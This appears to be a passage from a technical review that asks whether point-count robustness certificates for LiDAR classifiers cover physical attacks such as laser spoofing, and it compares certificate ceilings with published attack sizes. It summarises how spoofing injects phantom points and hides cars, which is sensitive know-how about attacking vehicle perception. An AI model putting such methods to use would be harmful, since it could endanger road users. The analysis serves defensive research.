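# Whether point-count robustness certificates cover physical attacks on LiDAR perception: laser spoofing, occlusion and placed objects

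## How LiDAR turns a scene into points, and what a robustness certificate promises

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser light. A LiDAR sensor on a self-driving car fires pulses in many known directions, times the reflections and turns each one into a point in three-dimensional space. Neural networks then look for cars, pedestrians and cyclists in the resulting point cloud. These networks make mistakes, and an attacker can cause more, for instance by shining a laser at the sensor or putting an odd object in the road. Such attacks add points to the cloud or remove them.

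A separate line of research has produced neural networks with robustness certificates. A certificate is a proof that the network's answer cannot change as long as an attacker adds, deletes or modifies at most a stated number of points. Research on physical attacks also counts points. Whether comparing the two counts can show which attacks the proofs cover depends on how the sensor works and on exactly what the proofs state.

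### From pulse to point

Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a laser pulse that bounces off a car 20 metres away gets back to the sensor after about 133 nanoseconds. The sensor uses half the round-trip time to calculate the distance, then combines that with the direction of the pulse to locate the reflection. Each detected reflection, called a return, becomes one point, usually recorded with the strength of the reflected light. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, describes this direct time-of-flight method as the most common LiDAR technology.

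In a typical rotating sensor, a column of lasers spins about a vertical axis, and each laser, or beam, sweeps out a ring. One scan is therefore a grid of directions with a distance in each cell. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that simulates attacks on recorded drives, models the main sensor of the Waymo Open Dataset as about 2,651 horizontal directions by 64 beams, or some 170,000 cells. Cells that point at open sky stay empty because nothing there reflects the pulse.

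Each LiDAR point marks the nearest solid surface along its ray (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*). The point cloud of a car therefore covers only the side facing the sensor, and whatever stands behind the car is missing. By default, the sensor also keeps only one return per direction, normally the strongest. The attack in *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Hau, Co and colleagues, 2021) exploits this setting by replacing the real return with a false one. An attacker who injects a point in front of a wall will usually delete a point on the wall as well.

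Some sensors offer a dual-return mode, which keeps two returns per direction. This helps when a pulse clips the edge of one object and continues to the next. In that mode, the 128-beam sensor that Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues (2026) tested in *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* delivers about 4.6 million points per second.

### How many points a car receives

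Because the grid has fixed angles, simple geometry gives a fair idea of how many points land on an object. Take the Velodyne HDL-64E, the sensor behind KITTI, a German driving dataset on which Sun, Hau and their co-authors all ran their attacks. It has 64 beams spread over 26.8 degrees. Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette (2023), in *MDT3D*, counted 1,863 points per beam on average in KITTI, which works out at roughly 0.2 degrees between neighbouring points across and 0.4 degrees between beams. (Readers may meet a finer figure. *Estimation of Looming from LiDAR* (2022) lists 0.09 degrees for the same sensor, but its 1.3 million points per second, at ten turns a second over 64 beams, imply about 0.18.)

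The back of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, seen from 20 m, spans 5.2 degrees by 4.3 degrees. That makes about 26 columns and 11 rows, or 280 points. From 40 m both angles halve, and about 70 points remain. In general

N ≈ (w × h) / (d² × a × b),

where w and h are the width and height of the surface, d is its distance, and a and b are the two angular spacings in radians. The distance enters squared, so at 80 m the same car gets 17 points. A car seen side-on gets more, around 600 at 20 m if it is 3.9 m long. These are geometric estimates, not measurements.

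These estimates agree reasonably well with a measured count. Sun and colleagues report that a real car 5 to 8 m ahead in KITTI contains around 2,000 points and takes up about 15 degrees horizontally. A car 1.8 m wide fills 15 degrees at 6.8 m, and the formula then gives about 2,400 points. This is about a fifth too high, which is unsurprising because the outline of a car does not fill a rectangle.

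The table applies the same estimate to four driving datasets. The spacings follow from numbers reported by Soum-Fontez and colleagues, except Waymo's horizontal spacing, which comes from Zhang and colleagues. The last column gives measured averages over cars at all distances.

| Dataset | Beams | Spacing, across × up | Estimate at 20 m | Estimate at 40 m | Average per car in Soum-Fontez and colleagues |
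|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 64 | 0.2° × 0.4° | 280 | 70 | 253 |
| Waymo | 64 | 0.136° × 0.32° | 510 | 130 | 530 |
| ONCE | 40 | 0.23° × 1.0° | 95 | 24 | 424 |
| nuScenes | 32 | 0.33° × 1.3° | 50 | 13 | 108 |

ONCE looks like an outlier, which Soum-Fontez and colleagues attribute to its cars being closer to the sensor in the narrow streets of dense Chinese cities. The average number of points per car depends heavily on which cars are counted. In the table, Waymo has about five times as many points per car as nuScenes, but *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found ten times as many. That paper used the combined cloud from Waymo's five sensors and counted only cars within 70 m and in view of the front camera.

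The estimates also assume evenly spaced beams, but many newer sensors concentrate their beams near the horizon, where the traffic is. In *MR-LiDAR*, a roadside comparison of four sensors, Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026) calculated that 43 beams of an 80-beam sensor cross a car at 20 m, 21 at 40 m and 10 at 80 m. With even spacing, the numbers would be 14, 7 and 4. In both layouts, the number of beams on the car roughly halves when the distance doubles. But with points 0.2 degrees apart horizontally, 43 beams put about 1,100 points on the car at 20 m, four times the KITTI figure.

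When beams are unevenly spaced, the inverse-square rule also fails close to the sensor. Degenstein and colleagues drove a vehicle away from a real 128-beam sensor and found a bend in the plot of point count against distance at 13 m, presumably where the whole vehicle first fits inside the dense band of beams. A simulated sensor with 128 evenly spaced beams put far too many points on the vehicle within 30 m, and beyond that the point count fell too quickly.

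Smaller road users get fewer points at every range. Cui and colleagues found about as many points on a bicycle at 20 m as on a car at 40 m. Ordinary occlusion also removes points. When a parked vehicle partly hid the moving car, the 128-beam sensor lost a median of 78% of the car's points. Cui and colleagues discarded every frame with fewer than 40 points on the target, because annotators could not reliably tell the object's position and orientation from a single such frame. A 16-beam sensor reached that limit at about 20 m.

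### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier takes a point cloud already cropped to one object and gives it one label, such as "car" or "pedestrian". A detector takes the whole scan and has to find the objects first. *Exorcising "Wraith"* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector's output as a category and a bounding box for each object. The box is a cuboid that marks where the object is. Each box has a confidence score, and the software drops boxes that score below a threshold.

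A classifier can only assign the wrong label, but a detector can also miss a car, report one where there is none, or put a real car in the wrong place. Researchers count a predicted box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is high enough. This is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover, and the usual threshold for cars is 0.7.

Zhang and colleagues use the same threshold to score attacks. An injection succeeds if some predicted box has an overlap of at least 0.7 with the intended phantom, and a removal succeeds if no predicted box overlaps the real car by that much. The removal criterion is rather lenient towards the attacker. For a car 2.1 m wide, a box of the right size placed half a metre too far to one side has an overlap of only 0.62, so the car counts as removed even though the detector clearly found it.

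Detectors also do worse on distant objects when nobody is attacking them. Wang and colleagues trained the detector PointRCNN on KITTI. Its average precision, a standard accuracy score out of 100, was 84.9 for cars within 30 m, 51.4 from 30 to 50 m and 12.0 from 50 to 70 m. The researchers suspect the last figure partly reflects a shortage of distant cars in the training data. Sparse points probably explain some of the decline too, since accuracy at long range also fell sharply on nuScenes, which uses a 32-beam LiDAR.

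### Threat models, certificates and certified accuracy

A threat model is the set of changes that one assumes an attacker can make. Sun and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the neural network and can place at most 200 false points, at a distance of the attacker's choice but within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees. Their equipment could reliably produce no more than 200 points, so a better laser would require a different threat model.

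Point-count certificates assume an abstract attacker whose only limit is the number of points it can change, t. Let X be the clean cloud, the cloud as it would be without an attack, and let B(X, t) be the set of all clouds that can be made from X with at most t changes. Depending on the certificate, the changes may be additions, deletions, modifications or any mixture of these. The attacker can put points anywhere, so B(X, t) includes clouds that no laser or object could produce. In this respect the abstract attacker is stronger than a real one.

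A certificate for a classifier f on the cloud X is a proof that f(X′) = f(X) for every X′ in B(X, t). Such proofs typically rely on a vote over many small parts of the cloud, because a few changed points can affect only a limited number of votes. The largest t for which the proof holds is the certified perturbation size of X.

The certified perturbation size differs from one point cloud to the next, and the certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same. If the classifier mistakes a pedestrian for a traffic cone, the wrong label may still have a large certified perturbation size. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at t, the share of test clouds that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified perturbation size of at least t.

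Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten test clouds right, with certified perturbation sizes of 0, 4, 9, 15, 15, 22, 40 and 60. Its certified accuracy is 80% at t = 0, 50% at t = 10 and 10% at t = 50. The other seven correctly classified clouds may also withstand an attack on 50 points, but their certificates do not guarantee it.

The number of points on an object sets an upper limit on t, whatever proof is used. If a car and a pedestrian have n points each, an attacker who may modify n/2 points can turn either one into a hybrid made of half the car's points and half the pedestrian's. The classifier gives the hybrid only one label, so the car and the pedestrian cannot both keep their correct labels under n/2 modifications. The limit is 140 when each object has 280 points, and 35 when each has 70. If the attacker adds points instead, the same argument gives a limit of n, because adding n points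 to either cloud can produce the two clouds combined. A certificate computed for a dense cloud may therefore be impossible to achieve for the same kind of object farther away, where it has fewer points.

Most LiDAR defences come with no proof. Their designers test them against known attacks and report how many still work. CARLO, a defence by Sun and colleagues, checks whether a detected car blocks the laser as a solid object would. In their tests, it cut the mean success rate of their own spoofing attack from around 80% to 5.5%. Xiao and colleagues later tested defences against three known attacks that forge cars. The best earlier defence removed fewer than 30% of the forged cars, while their own removed at least 70% in most cases. This is an improvement, but it was shown only for those three attacks. A certificate covers every attack inside its threat model, including those nobody has thought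 of yet, but guarantees nothing about attacks outside it.

A proof about "at most t changed points" therefore helps on the road only if real attacks change no more than t points and cause the kind of error that the proof excludes, which is a changed label on an object already cut out of the scene. The published injection attacks that Zhang and colleagues list range from 140 to 16,000 points. Sun and colleagues ran into the second difficulty, the kind of error, when they considered adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked examples. They noted that the rigorous form of this defence is for classifiers and for changes with a bounded mathematical size, and that their attack on detectors did not fit any existing formulation of that kind.

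## How many changed points the certificates cover

PointGuard (2021) and PointCert (2023) account for most of the work on point-count certificates. Both run an ordinary classifier on many small parts of the point cloud and output the most common label. They differ in how they choose the parts, which largely determines how many changed points their proofs can cover.

### Counting the changes

Both methods measure an attack by its perturbation size, the smallest number of additions, deletions and modifications that turn the clean cloud P into the attacked cloud P′:

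d(P, P′) = max(|P|, |P′|) − |P ∩ P′|

Here |P| is the number of points in P, and P ∩ P′ contains the points that appear in both clouds.

Suppose P has ten points. If an attacker adds three, P′ has 13 points and still contains all ten originals, so d = 13 − 10 = 3. If the attacker deletes three, the larger cloud has ten points and the two share seven, so d = 10 − 7 = 3. Moving three points also gives 10 − 7 = 3, so a modification counts only once even though it is a deletion plus an addition. If the attacker deletes two points and adds five, P′ has 13 points, eight of them original, and d = 13 − 8 = 5. In general, d is the number of points deleted or the number added, whichever is larger.

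This suits LiDAR fairly well, because a false return usually replaces a real one in the same direction. Each swap counts as one change, either a modification if the real point was on the same object or an addition if it was on a wall behind the object, outside the cropped cloud.

The formula takes no account of distance, however. Moving a point by a millimetre counts as much as moving it by 30 metres, and an attacker who shifts a whole car by a millimetre has changed every one of its points. (Certificates for rotations and small shifts exist, but they rest on different proofs.)

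### PointGuard: a vote among random subsamples

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) gave the first robustness proof that covers added and deleted points as well as modified ones. The classifier labels 10,000 random subsamples of k points each, and the method returns the most frequent label. With k = 16 and a cloud of 2,048 points, most subsamples contain no changed points if only a handful were changed.

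The certificate depends on the winner's lead, L. This is the share of all possible subsamples that get the winning label minus the share that get the runner-up. For r changed points in a cloud of n, the label provably stays the same if

- modification: L > 2 × (1 − C(n−r, k) / C(n, k))
- addition: L > C(n+r, k) / C(n, k) − 1
- deletion: L > 1 − C(n−r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points out of n. There is also a more general condition for attackers who mix all three operations.

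If 30 of 2,048 points are modified, 79% of the 16-point subsamples contain only untouched points, because C(2018, 16) / C(2048, 16) is 0.79. The proof assumes that the other 21%, which contain at least one modified point, all switch from the winning label to the runner-up. Each switch takes a vote from the winning label and gives it to the runner-up, so the lead shrinks by 42 percentage points. If the original lead was larger than that, the label cannot change.

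Liu and colleagues tested this on ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed 3D models in 40 classes. With 30 modified points, certified accuracy was 69.7%. PointNet, the undefended classifier they started from, had 0% accuracy when they attacked it by modifying the same number of points.

Adding points leaves all the old subsamples possible but creates new ones, and in the proof, all the new ones count against the winner. Deletions are much easier to withstand. PointGuard could have drawn any 16 of the remaining points before the attack, so deleting points cannot put anything false into a subsample. It can only make some subsamples unavailable. In the worst case, all of those had the right label, and the winner loses one vote for each while the runner-up gains none.

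For deletions, Liu and colleagues report certified accuracies of 73.4%, 64.3% and 53.5% at 50, 100 and 150 points. Since all three conditions depend on the same lead, each result implies one for additions and one for modifications. The first two columns of the table give the reported results, and the other two give the results calculated from the conditions.

| Certified accuracy, ModelNet40 | Deleted points (reported) | Added points (calculated) | Modified points (calculated) |
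|---|---|---|---|
| 73.4% | 50 | 36 | 22 |
| 64.3% | 100 | 56 | 40 |
| 53.5% | 150 | 69 | 54 |

The reported 69.7% at 30 modified points falls between the first two rows, about where we would expect it. So PointGuard certifies roughly half of these test clouds against about 70 added points.

PointGuard has to estimate the shares that determine the lead from the 10,000 subsamples it draws, because a cloud of 2,048 points has about 4 × 10³⁹ subsamples of 16 points. The certificate is therefore probabilistic rather than a proof in the usual sense. At the published setting, it may be wrong with a probability of up to 0.0001 per cloud. If a car's sensor turns ten times a second with 20 objects in view, it produces 200 clouds a second, so there could be a faulty certificate every 50 seconds on average. A faulty certificate does harm only if somebody is attacking that object at that moment.

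Before PointGuard, the obvious candidate was randomized smoothing, the standard certificate for image classifiers. It adds random noise to the input many times and proves that the label stays the same under any change whose total size is below some radius. It cannot handle added or deleted points because the input size must stay fixed. For modified points, Liu and colleagues converted the radius into a number of points by assuming each point could move across the whole space, a distance of 3.46 units on ModelNet40. At their noise level, a standard deviation of 0.5, certifying even one point would require all but about two in a trillion noisy copies to get the same label, so certified accuracy at 30 modified points was 0%.

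### PointCert: one vote per group

*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removes the randomness by using each point's coordinates to assign it to one of m non-overlapping groups. It writes the coordinates as a string and feeds the string to a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any text into a large, random-looking number. The remainder after dividing that number by m is the group number. A point therefore always lands in the same group, whatever the attacker does to the other points. The classifier then labels each non-empty group, and each label counts as one vote. A fixed order of the classes settles ties.

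An added point can spoil only the group it lands in, and a deleted point only the group it came from. A modified point can spoil two, the group it left and the one it joined. If τ is the number of groups that one change can affect, t changes affect at most τt groups. Each affected group can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, so the certified perturbation size is

t = ⌊vote margin / 2τ⌋

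with τ = 1 for additions or deletions and τ = 2 for modifications or any mixture. The brackets mean rounding down. The vote margin is the winner's votes minus the runner-up's, less one if the runner-up would win a tie.

Suppose 310 of 400 groups get the label "chair", 60 get "stool" and the rest get other labels. The margin is 250, or 249 if ties go to "stool". The label "chair" is therefore safe against 125 or 124 added points, respectively, the same number of deleted points, or 62 modified points in either case.

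Zhang, Jia and colleagues used ModelNet40 clouds with 10,000 points each and m = 400, or about 25 points per group. Certified accuracy was 79% when the attacker could perturb 50 points in any way. By the formula, the correctly certified clouds had a margin of at least 200 votes out of 400, so the same 79% holds for 100 added or 100 deleted points. The classifier behind these figures was trained on groups of this size. A classifier trained only on whole clouds did worse, as expected, since its training included no objects made of 25 points. Adding a network to fill in the missing points before classification recovered part of the loss.

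The published version of *PointCert* compares m = 200, 400, 600 and 800 groups. With fewer groups, each group has more points and the classifier labels it more reliably, but each changed point affects a larger share of the vote. Accuracy without an attack is therefore higher at small m, but certified accuracy falls to zero after fewer changed points. PointGuard has the same trade-off in its subsample size k, because small subsamples rarely contain a changed point but are harder to classify.

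The supplement repeats the experiments on ScanObjectNN, a dataset of scanned real objects in 15 classes. It uses one variant with only the object, which averages 9,594 points per cloud, and one with some background, which averages 9,774. The curves cover the same range as those for ModelNet40, up to 200 added or deleted points at the default setting. Real scans are a more relevant test for LiDAR than computer models, but these scans have more than 30 times as many points as the back of a car 20 m from the KITTI sensor.

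At 50 perturbed points, PointCert's certified accuracy was 79% and PointGuard's was 0%, but the 0% follows from the choice of k. To make the comparison fair, Zhang, Jia and colleagues chose k = 256, which gave the two methods similar accuracy without an attack. With that k and 10,000 points, PointGuard cannot certify more than 26 modified points, even if every subsample gets the same label.

With k = 16, the lead that protects a 2,048-point cloud against 30 modifications would protect a 10,000-point cloud against about 146, which is more than the most PointCert can certify at m = 400. If 16 random points from the denser cloud are as easy to classify as 16 from the sparser one, PointGuard would have a certified accuracy of about 70% against that many modifications. Zhang, Jia and colleagues tried smaller values of k and found that PointGuard then tolerated more perturbed points but had much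 lower accuracy without an attack. They also trained on only half of the training data. PointCert is probably the better choice for small attacks on dense clouds, and it has the advantage of a deterministic guarantee, but the claim that it always beats PointGuard seems too strong.

### What the proofs have going for them

Both certificates cover every possible position of the changed points, even if the attacker knows the network's weights and the hash function. Real attackers have much less control. In PointCert's worst case, every added point lands in a different group. A point's group depends on the last digits of its coordinates, which an attacker shining a laser at a moving car can hardly choose. If the points land in groups at random, the attacker needs about 277 of them on average to reach half of the 400 groups, instead of the worst-case 200.

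This generality is useful because defences without a proof have a poor record. Zhang, Jia and colleagues cite attackers who took the defence into account and had a 100% success rate against classifiers trained to resist attacks. They also found that adding or modifying a single point out of 10,000 can substantially reduce the accuracy of an undefended classifier.

PointGuard's certified accuracy is also close to the accuracy of an unproven defence. DUP-Net, which discards outlying points before classification, had accuracies of 76.1%, 67.7% and 57.7% on ModelNet40 against a particular attack that deleted 50, 100 and 150 points. PointGuard's certified accuracies are 3 to 4 percentage points lower, but they are lower bounds for every attack that deletes that many points, while a stronger attack could reduce DUP-Net's accuracy further.

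The bounds are also tight. Liu and colleagues prove that for any number of changes above the certified size, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its label or end in a tie. Zhang, Jia and colleagues prove the corresponding result for PointCert. Certifying more changes from the same votes therefore requires knowing something else about the classifier. The actual classifier does not necessarily fail one point beyond its certificate. Most real classifiers do not change their label whenever a subsample contains one bad point, and a proof that used this fact could certify more changes. Liu and colleagues mention this as future work.

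### The ceilings

The conditions show the largest number of changed points that could be certified with a perfect classifier, meaning one that gives every subsample or group the correct label.

With m = 400, the margin is then 400, and PointCert certifies at most about 200 added or deleted points, or about 100 modified points. At m = 800, these limits double to 400 and 200. The limits don't depend on the number of points in the cloud, as long as every group has at least one.

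At its published settings, PointGuard can certify at most 90 added, 86 modified or 634 deleted points. Halving k to 8 roughly doubles the limits for added and modified points, to 184 and 169. The plots in the published version of *PointGuard* run to 100 points for additions and modifications and to just over 600 for deletions, which is consistent with the limits at the published settings.

The limit on additions is 90 points. With that many added, just over half of all 16-point subsamples contain none of them, and one more would put an added point in most subsamples.

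The limit on deletions arises instead because PointGuard classifies only 10,000 subsamples. Even if all of them get the same label, up to 0.13% of the others might not, and an attacker who deletes enough points might leave mostly those. If all subsamples were certain to get the same label, deletion could never change it, and the proof would hold until fewer than 16 points were left. Drawing ten times as many subsamples would raise the limit on deletions from 634 to about 820, but would barely change the other two limits.

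The table lists the ceilings, which are all calculated from the published conditions rather than measured. It includes two settings for a car with 280 points.

| Method and setting | Points in the cloud | Added | Modified | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGuard, k = 16 | 2,048 | 90 | 86 | 634 |
| PointGuard, k = 256 | 10,000 | 26 | 26 | 227 |
| PointCert, 400 groups | 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
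| PointGuard, k = 16 | 280 | 12 | 11 | 84 |
| PointCert, 11 groups | 280 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

### A car with 280 points

Neither method has been tested at these settings on an object as sparse as a car 20 m from a 64-beam sensor, which the previous section estimated at 280 points. PointGuard's ceilings for additions and modifications are nearly proportional to n, so they drop to 12 and 11 for that car. At 40 m, where the car has 70 points, PointGuard can certify at most 2 added points. At 80 m, it cannot certify even one, because each subsample takes 16 of the car's 17 points. The published ceiling of 90 corresponds to a car about 7 m ahead.

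These are best cases. If 16-point subsamples of the car were as easy to classify as those of ModelNet40 objects, PointGuard would certify about 64% of such cars against 7 added points. The car subsamples are probably harder to classify, because LiDAR records only the side of the car facing the sensor, while ModelNet40 clouds cover all sides of the object.

With 280 points, PointCert could certify at most 5 added points if each group kept 25 points, as in the experiments, because there would be only 11 groups. Dividing the points at random among 400 groups would raise the ceiling to about 100 added or 50 modified points, because about 200 groups would get at least one point. But about 70% of those 200 groups would contain a single point, and most of the others would contain two. No classifier can distinguish a car from a hedge using one point, so the votes would be close to guesswork and the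 margin close to zero.

(There is also a small flaw in the theory at this end. The tightness proof for deletions assumes that a group still has a vote after it loses a point. A group with one point loses its vote altogether, which costs the winner one vote and gives the runner-up nothing. For very sparse clouds, the formula is therefore too pessimistic about deletions.)

For the same number of points per vote, PointGuard has a higher limit than PointCert on how many changed points it can certify. If each vote uses s points, the limit for added points is about 0.69 n/s for PointGuard and 0.5 n/s for PointCert. For modified points, the limits are about 0.69 n/s and 0.25 n/s. PointGuard's limits are higher because its subsamples overlap, but its guarantee is probabilistic and it runs the classifier 10,000 times per cloud. PointCert needs at most 400 runs, which took under 0.51 seconds per cloud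 in the paper's experiments. A sensor that turns ten times a second completes up to five scans in that time.

An injection attack that adds 4,200 points is well within the published range. Each added point can shrink PointCert's margin by two, so covering this attack requires at least 8,400 groups, all labeled correctly. Empty groups aren't counted in the vote, so the cloud must contain at least 8,400 points, 30 times as many as the car has. With 25 points per group, it would need 210,000 points, more than the about 170,000 directions in a full scan of the main Waymo sensor. PointGuard with k = 16 would need a cloud of about 95,000 points.

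### Newer certificates

No point-count certificate from 2025 or 2026 appears to raise these numbers. The most recent certificate for point clouds is FreqCert, from *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025). It also uses a vote among parts of the cloud, but it limits how far the points move in total and assumes that their number stays the same. Zhou and colleagues name PointGuard and PointCert as the existing voting methods for added and deleted points, and object that neither can certify anything when an attacker moves many points slightly. FreqCert addresses this weakness of counting, noted above, but does not certify larger counts. In July 2026, the related-work section of *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (2026) still gave PointGuard as its example of a certified defence for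 3D classification.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues ended their PointCert paper by suggesting better hash functions and an extension to graphs (networks of nodes and edges, such as social networks). Researchers have since taken up the second suggestion. *AGNNCert* (2025) describes and extends a method that hashes the edges or nodes of a graph into subgraphs and takes a vote among them. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) does something similar for attacks on training data. There are also certificates for networks that combine camera and LiDAR input.

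### A limit for every classifier

A better method could certify more than 12 added points for a 280-point car, but the hybrid of half a car and half a pedestrian from the previous section shows a limit that holds for any classifier and any proof. Two n-point clouds with different labels cannot both be certified for n/2 modifications or for n additions.

The argument assumes that the two clouds share no points. This is harmless, since two measured clouds almost never contain exactly the same point.

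Because of the limit, all clouds of n points certified for n/2 modifications must receive the same predicted label. Certified accuracy for that many modifications therefore cannot exceed the share of the most common class. With 40 equally common classes, the maximum is 2.5%, which a classifier can reach by giving every cloud the same label.

Deletions do not create this conflict. If two clouds share no points, the only way an attacker can make them identical by deleting points is to empty both. This is the underlying reason PointGuard's numbers are so much higher for deletion.

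For a 280-point cloud, PointGuard's ceilings of 12 added and 11 modified points are 4% and 8% of the limits. The gap comes entirely from k, the number of points per vote. With k = 1, PointGuard's conditions give exactly the limits of n additions and n/2 modifications, so the voting scheme can reach them in principle, but only with a classifier that can recognise a car from one point. Larger certificates will have to come mainly from classifiers that need fewer points per vote, or from proofs that use some knowledge of the classifier.

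The attack with 4,200 added points lies far beyond the limit for two 280-point objects. A classifier could still certify a 280-point car against it, but then it could not certify a nearby truck with 4,200 points against 280 additions. Adding the truck's points to the car produces the same combined cloud as adding the car's points to the truck, and the car's certificate means the classifier must label that cloud "car".

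## Points added by laser and electromagnetic injection

After each pulse, a LiDAR sensor keeps its receiver open long enough for an echo to return from its maximum range. Any light that arrives in that window looks like a genuine echo, as *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), which describes a more secure sensor chip, points out.

Anyone who can shine a laser into the receiver can create points, because the sensor calculates a distance from the attacker's pulse as if it were an echo. If the pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the sensor fired, the false point appears 15 metres away, whether the attacker's laser is 5 metres away or 50. The pulse's timing also determines the direction of the false point, because the sensor fires in one direction after another.

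In the earliest demonstrations, from 2015, attackers recorded the sensor's pulses and sent them back. A copy cannot arrive earlier than a reflection from the attacker's device, so the false points never appeared closer than the device. To place a false point closer, the attacker has to send a pulse before the sensor's pulse reaches the device, which requires predicting when the sensor will fire. This is possible with older sensors because they fire in a fixed sequence. Researchers call such attacks synchronised.

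### Why a false point usually counts as a modification

A sensor normally keeps one return per direction, so a false point usually replaces a real one. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds under the Principle of LiDARs* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) applied this limit to its simulated attacks by requiring every false point to lie on one of the sensor's rays, with at most one point per ray. The sensor keeps the attacker's pulse because it comes straight from a laser and is stronger than the real echo, which has lost most of its light scattering off a surface. This happens even when the false point lies behind the real surface, which is how Hau and colleagues moved points off real objects.

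By the measure from the previous section, the perturbation size of an injection is the number of false points, because each false point displaces at most one real one. But the certificate for additions applies only if every original point is still there. If even one is missing, the defender needs the certificate for modifications or mixtures, which covers fewer changes. At the published settings, the maximum falls from 200 points to 100 for PointCert, but only from 90 to 86 for PointGuard.

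Whether a false point replaces a real one depends on the scene and on which cloud the certificate covers. A false point in the direction of open sky is an addition. In a whole scan, most beams below the horizon hit something solid, so most false points replace real ones and count as modifications. In a cloud cropped to one object, false points that replace only the background count as additions, because the crop leaves the background out.

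An attacker can also try to add points without removing any real ones. Yang and colleagues simulated an attack that hides a car by placing false points just above it, so the car keeps all its own points. If a sensor in dual-return mode kept both the real echo and the false one, the false point would also be an addition. A defender can't know in advance which case will occur, so they have to use the smaller number.

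### From 60 points to 4,200

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes an indoor bench attack on a Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating sensor with 16 beams. Earlier researchers had added ten false points in a single horizontal line. Cao and colleagues added about 100, across all 16 beams and 8 degrees horizontally, but only about 60 appeared reliably. They could shape the pattern but found it difficult to place points precisely.

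To see what these points do to a detector, the researchers added them to scans that a 64-beam sensor had recorded on roads in Sunnyvale, California. They left every real point in place, so their simulated attack only adds points. The detector came from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Their first attempts produced no phantom objects, whether they injected the recorded points at 100 different angles or used 100 random patterns of 160 points each.

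Cao and colleagues then used their full access to the network to search for the rotation, distance and height that would fool it. With 60 points, this produced a phantom 2 to 8 metres ahead in about 75% of attempts. Apollo classified every phantom as a vehicle, and in its simulator one of them made a car brake from 43 km/h to a stop within a second. The attack did not need great precision, since 90% of the attacks still worked when they recorded the 60 points again and applied the same transformation.

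Attacks with 60 well-placed points usually worked, while 160 badly placed points had no effect. The attacker may not have to supply most of the false obstacle's points. One successful attack injected 20 points, but Apollo reported an obstacle containing 283 because it had grouped reflections from the road with the injected points.

Both certificates can cover 60 changed points, at least for dense clouds. The results in the previous section imply that PointCert's certified accuracy for 60 added points is at least 79%, and PointGuard's is between 53.5% and 64.3%. If the 60 points count as modifications, PointGuard's certified accuracy is below 53.5%, and PointCert can certify only clouds where the winning label leads by at least 240 of 400 votes.

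But those clouds had 10,000 and 2,048 points. For a car with 280 points, PointGuard's ceiling is 11 modifications, and the attack adds more than five times that many points. The ceiling reaches 60 only when the cloud has about 1,430 points, which the KITTI sensor records from a car about 9 metres away.

Cao and colleagues had tailored their patterns to Apollo. Sun and colleagues took 20 such patterns that fooled a newer version of Apollo and tried them on two other detectors, PointPillars and PointRCNN, but none worked. They then looked for a weakness common to all three detectors and found one in how the detectors treat hidden cars.

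Detectors have to recognise distant and partly hidden cars from few points. A nearby car in plain view should return about 2,000 points, but the three detectors that Sun and colleagues attacked did not check whether anything was in the way. The researchers took a 3D model of a car, computed which points a sensor would record if other objects hid most of it, and placed those points on the open road 5 to 8 metres ahead. In tests on about 15,000 KITTI samples, the attack with 60 points generally worked more than 80% of the time on all three detectors.

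Their equipment could place up to 200 points, the most additions PointCert can certify with 400 groups and twice the most modifications it can certify. PointGuard can certify fewer than 100 points in either case.

*PLA-LiDAR* (2023) raised the maximum to 4,200 points. It also moved testing from software to hardware, using a laser to inject chosen shapes into two commercial sensors. The attacks created phantoms and hid real objects from three detectors. Counted as modifications, 4,200 points are 42 times PointCert's ceiling. A cloud would need at least 420,000 points for PointCert to certify it against them, twice the number calculated for additions in the previous section.

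### Nine sensors compared

Nearly all of this work used the VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, studied nine sensors and reported injection counts for seven. On the VLP-16, they injected 6,131 to 6,575 points indoors and 6,514 to 7,950 outdoors in daylight, from distances of 2 to 10 metres. They think the outdoor counts are higher because fewer real reflections compete with the false ones. If so, many of the extra points are additions rather than replacements for real points.

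These numbers are close to the geometric maximum. At ten turns a second, the VLP-16 fires its 16 beams about every 0.2 degrees, so an angle of 82.7 degrees contains about 6,600 directions. In one test, Sato and colleagues injected false points in 6,523 of them. A stronger laser could have added few more within that angle. Above a certain quality of equipment, then, the number of false points depends mostly on how wide an angle the attacker covers.

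Sato and colleagues also measured how accurately they could place the points, which earlier researchers had assumed rather than tested. They injected text and the shapes of a car and a person. Individual points missed their intended distance by about 10 centimetres, and the whole pattern shifted back and forth by about 35 centimetres between scans. Both errors are along the ray, because a false point can only appear on it.

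Simulations that included these errors placed phantom cars up to 14 metres ahead. Five detectors trained on KITTI reported the phantom in 80% to 100% of cases, though the criterion was generous, since any overlap between a predicted box and the intended car counted as a success. Still, a laser this accurate makes the tricks of the earlier attacks unnecessary, because the attacker can reproduce the complete visible surface of a nearby car. A detector that reports a car has then classified the point cloud correctly.

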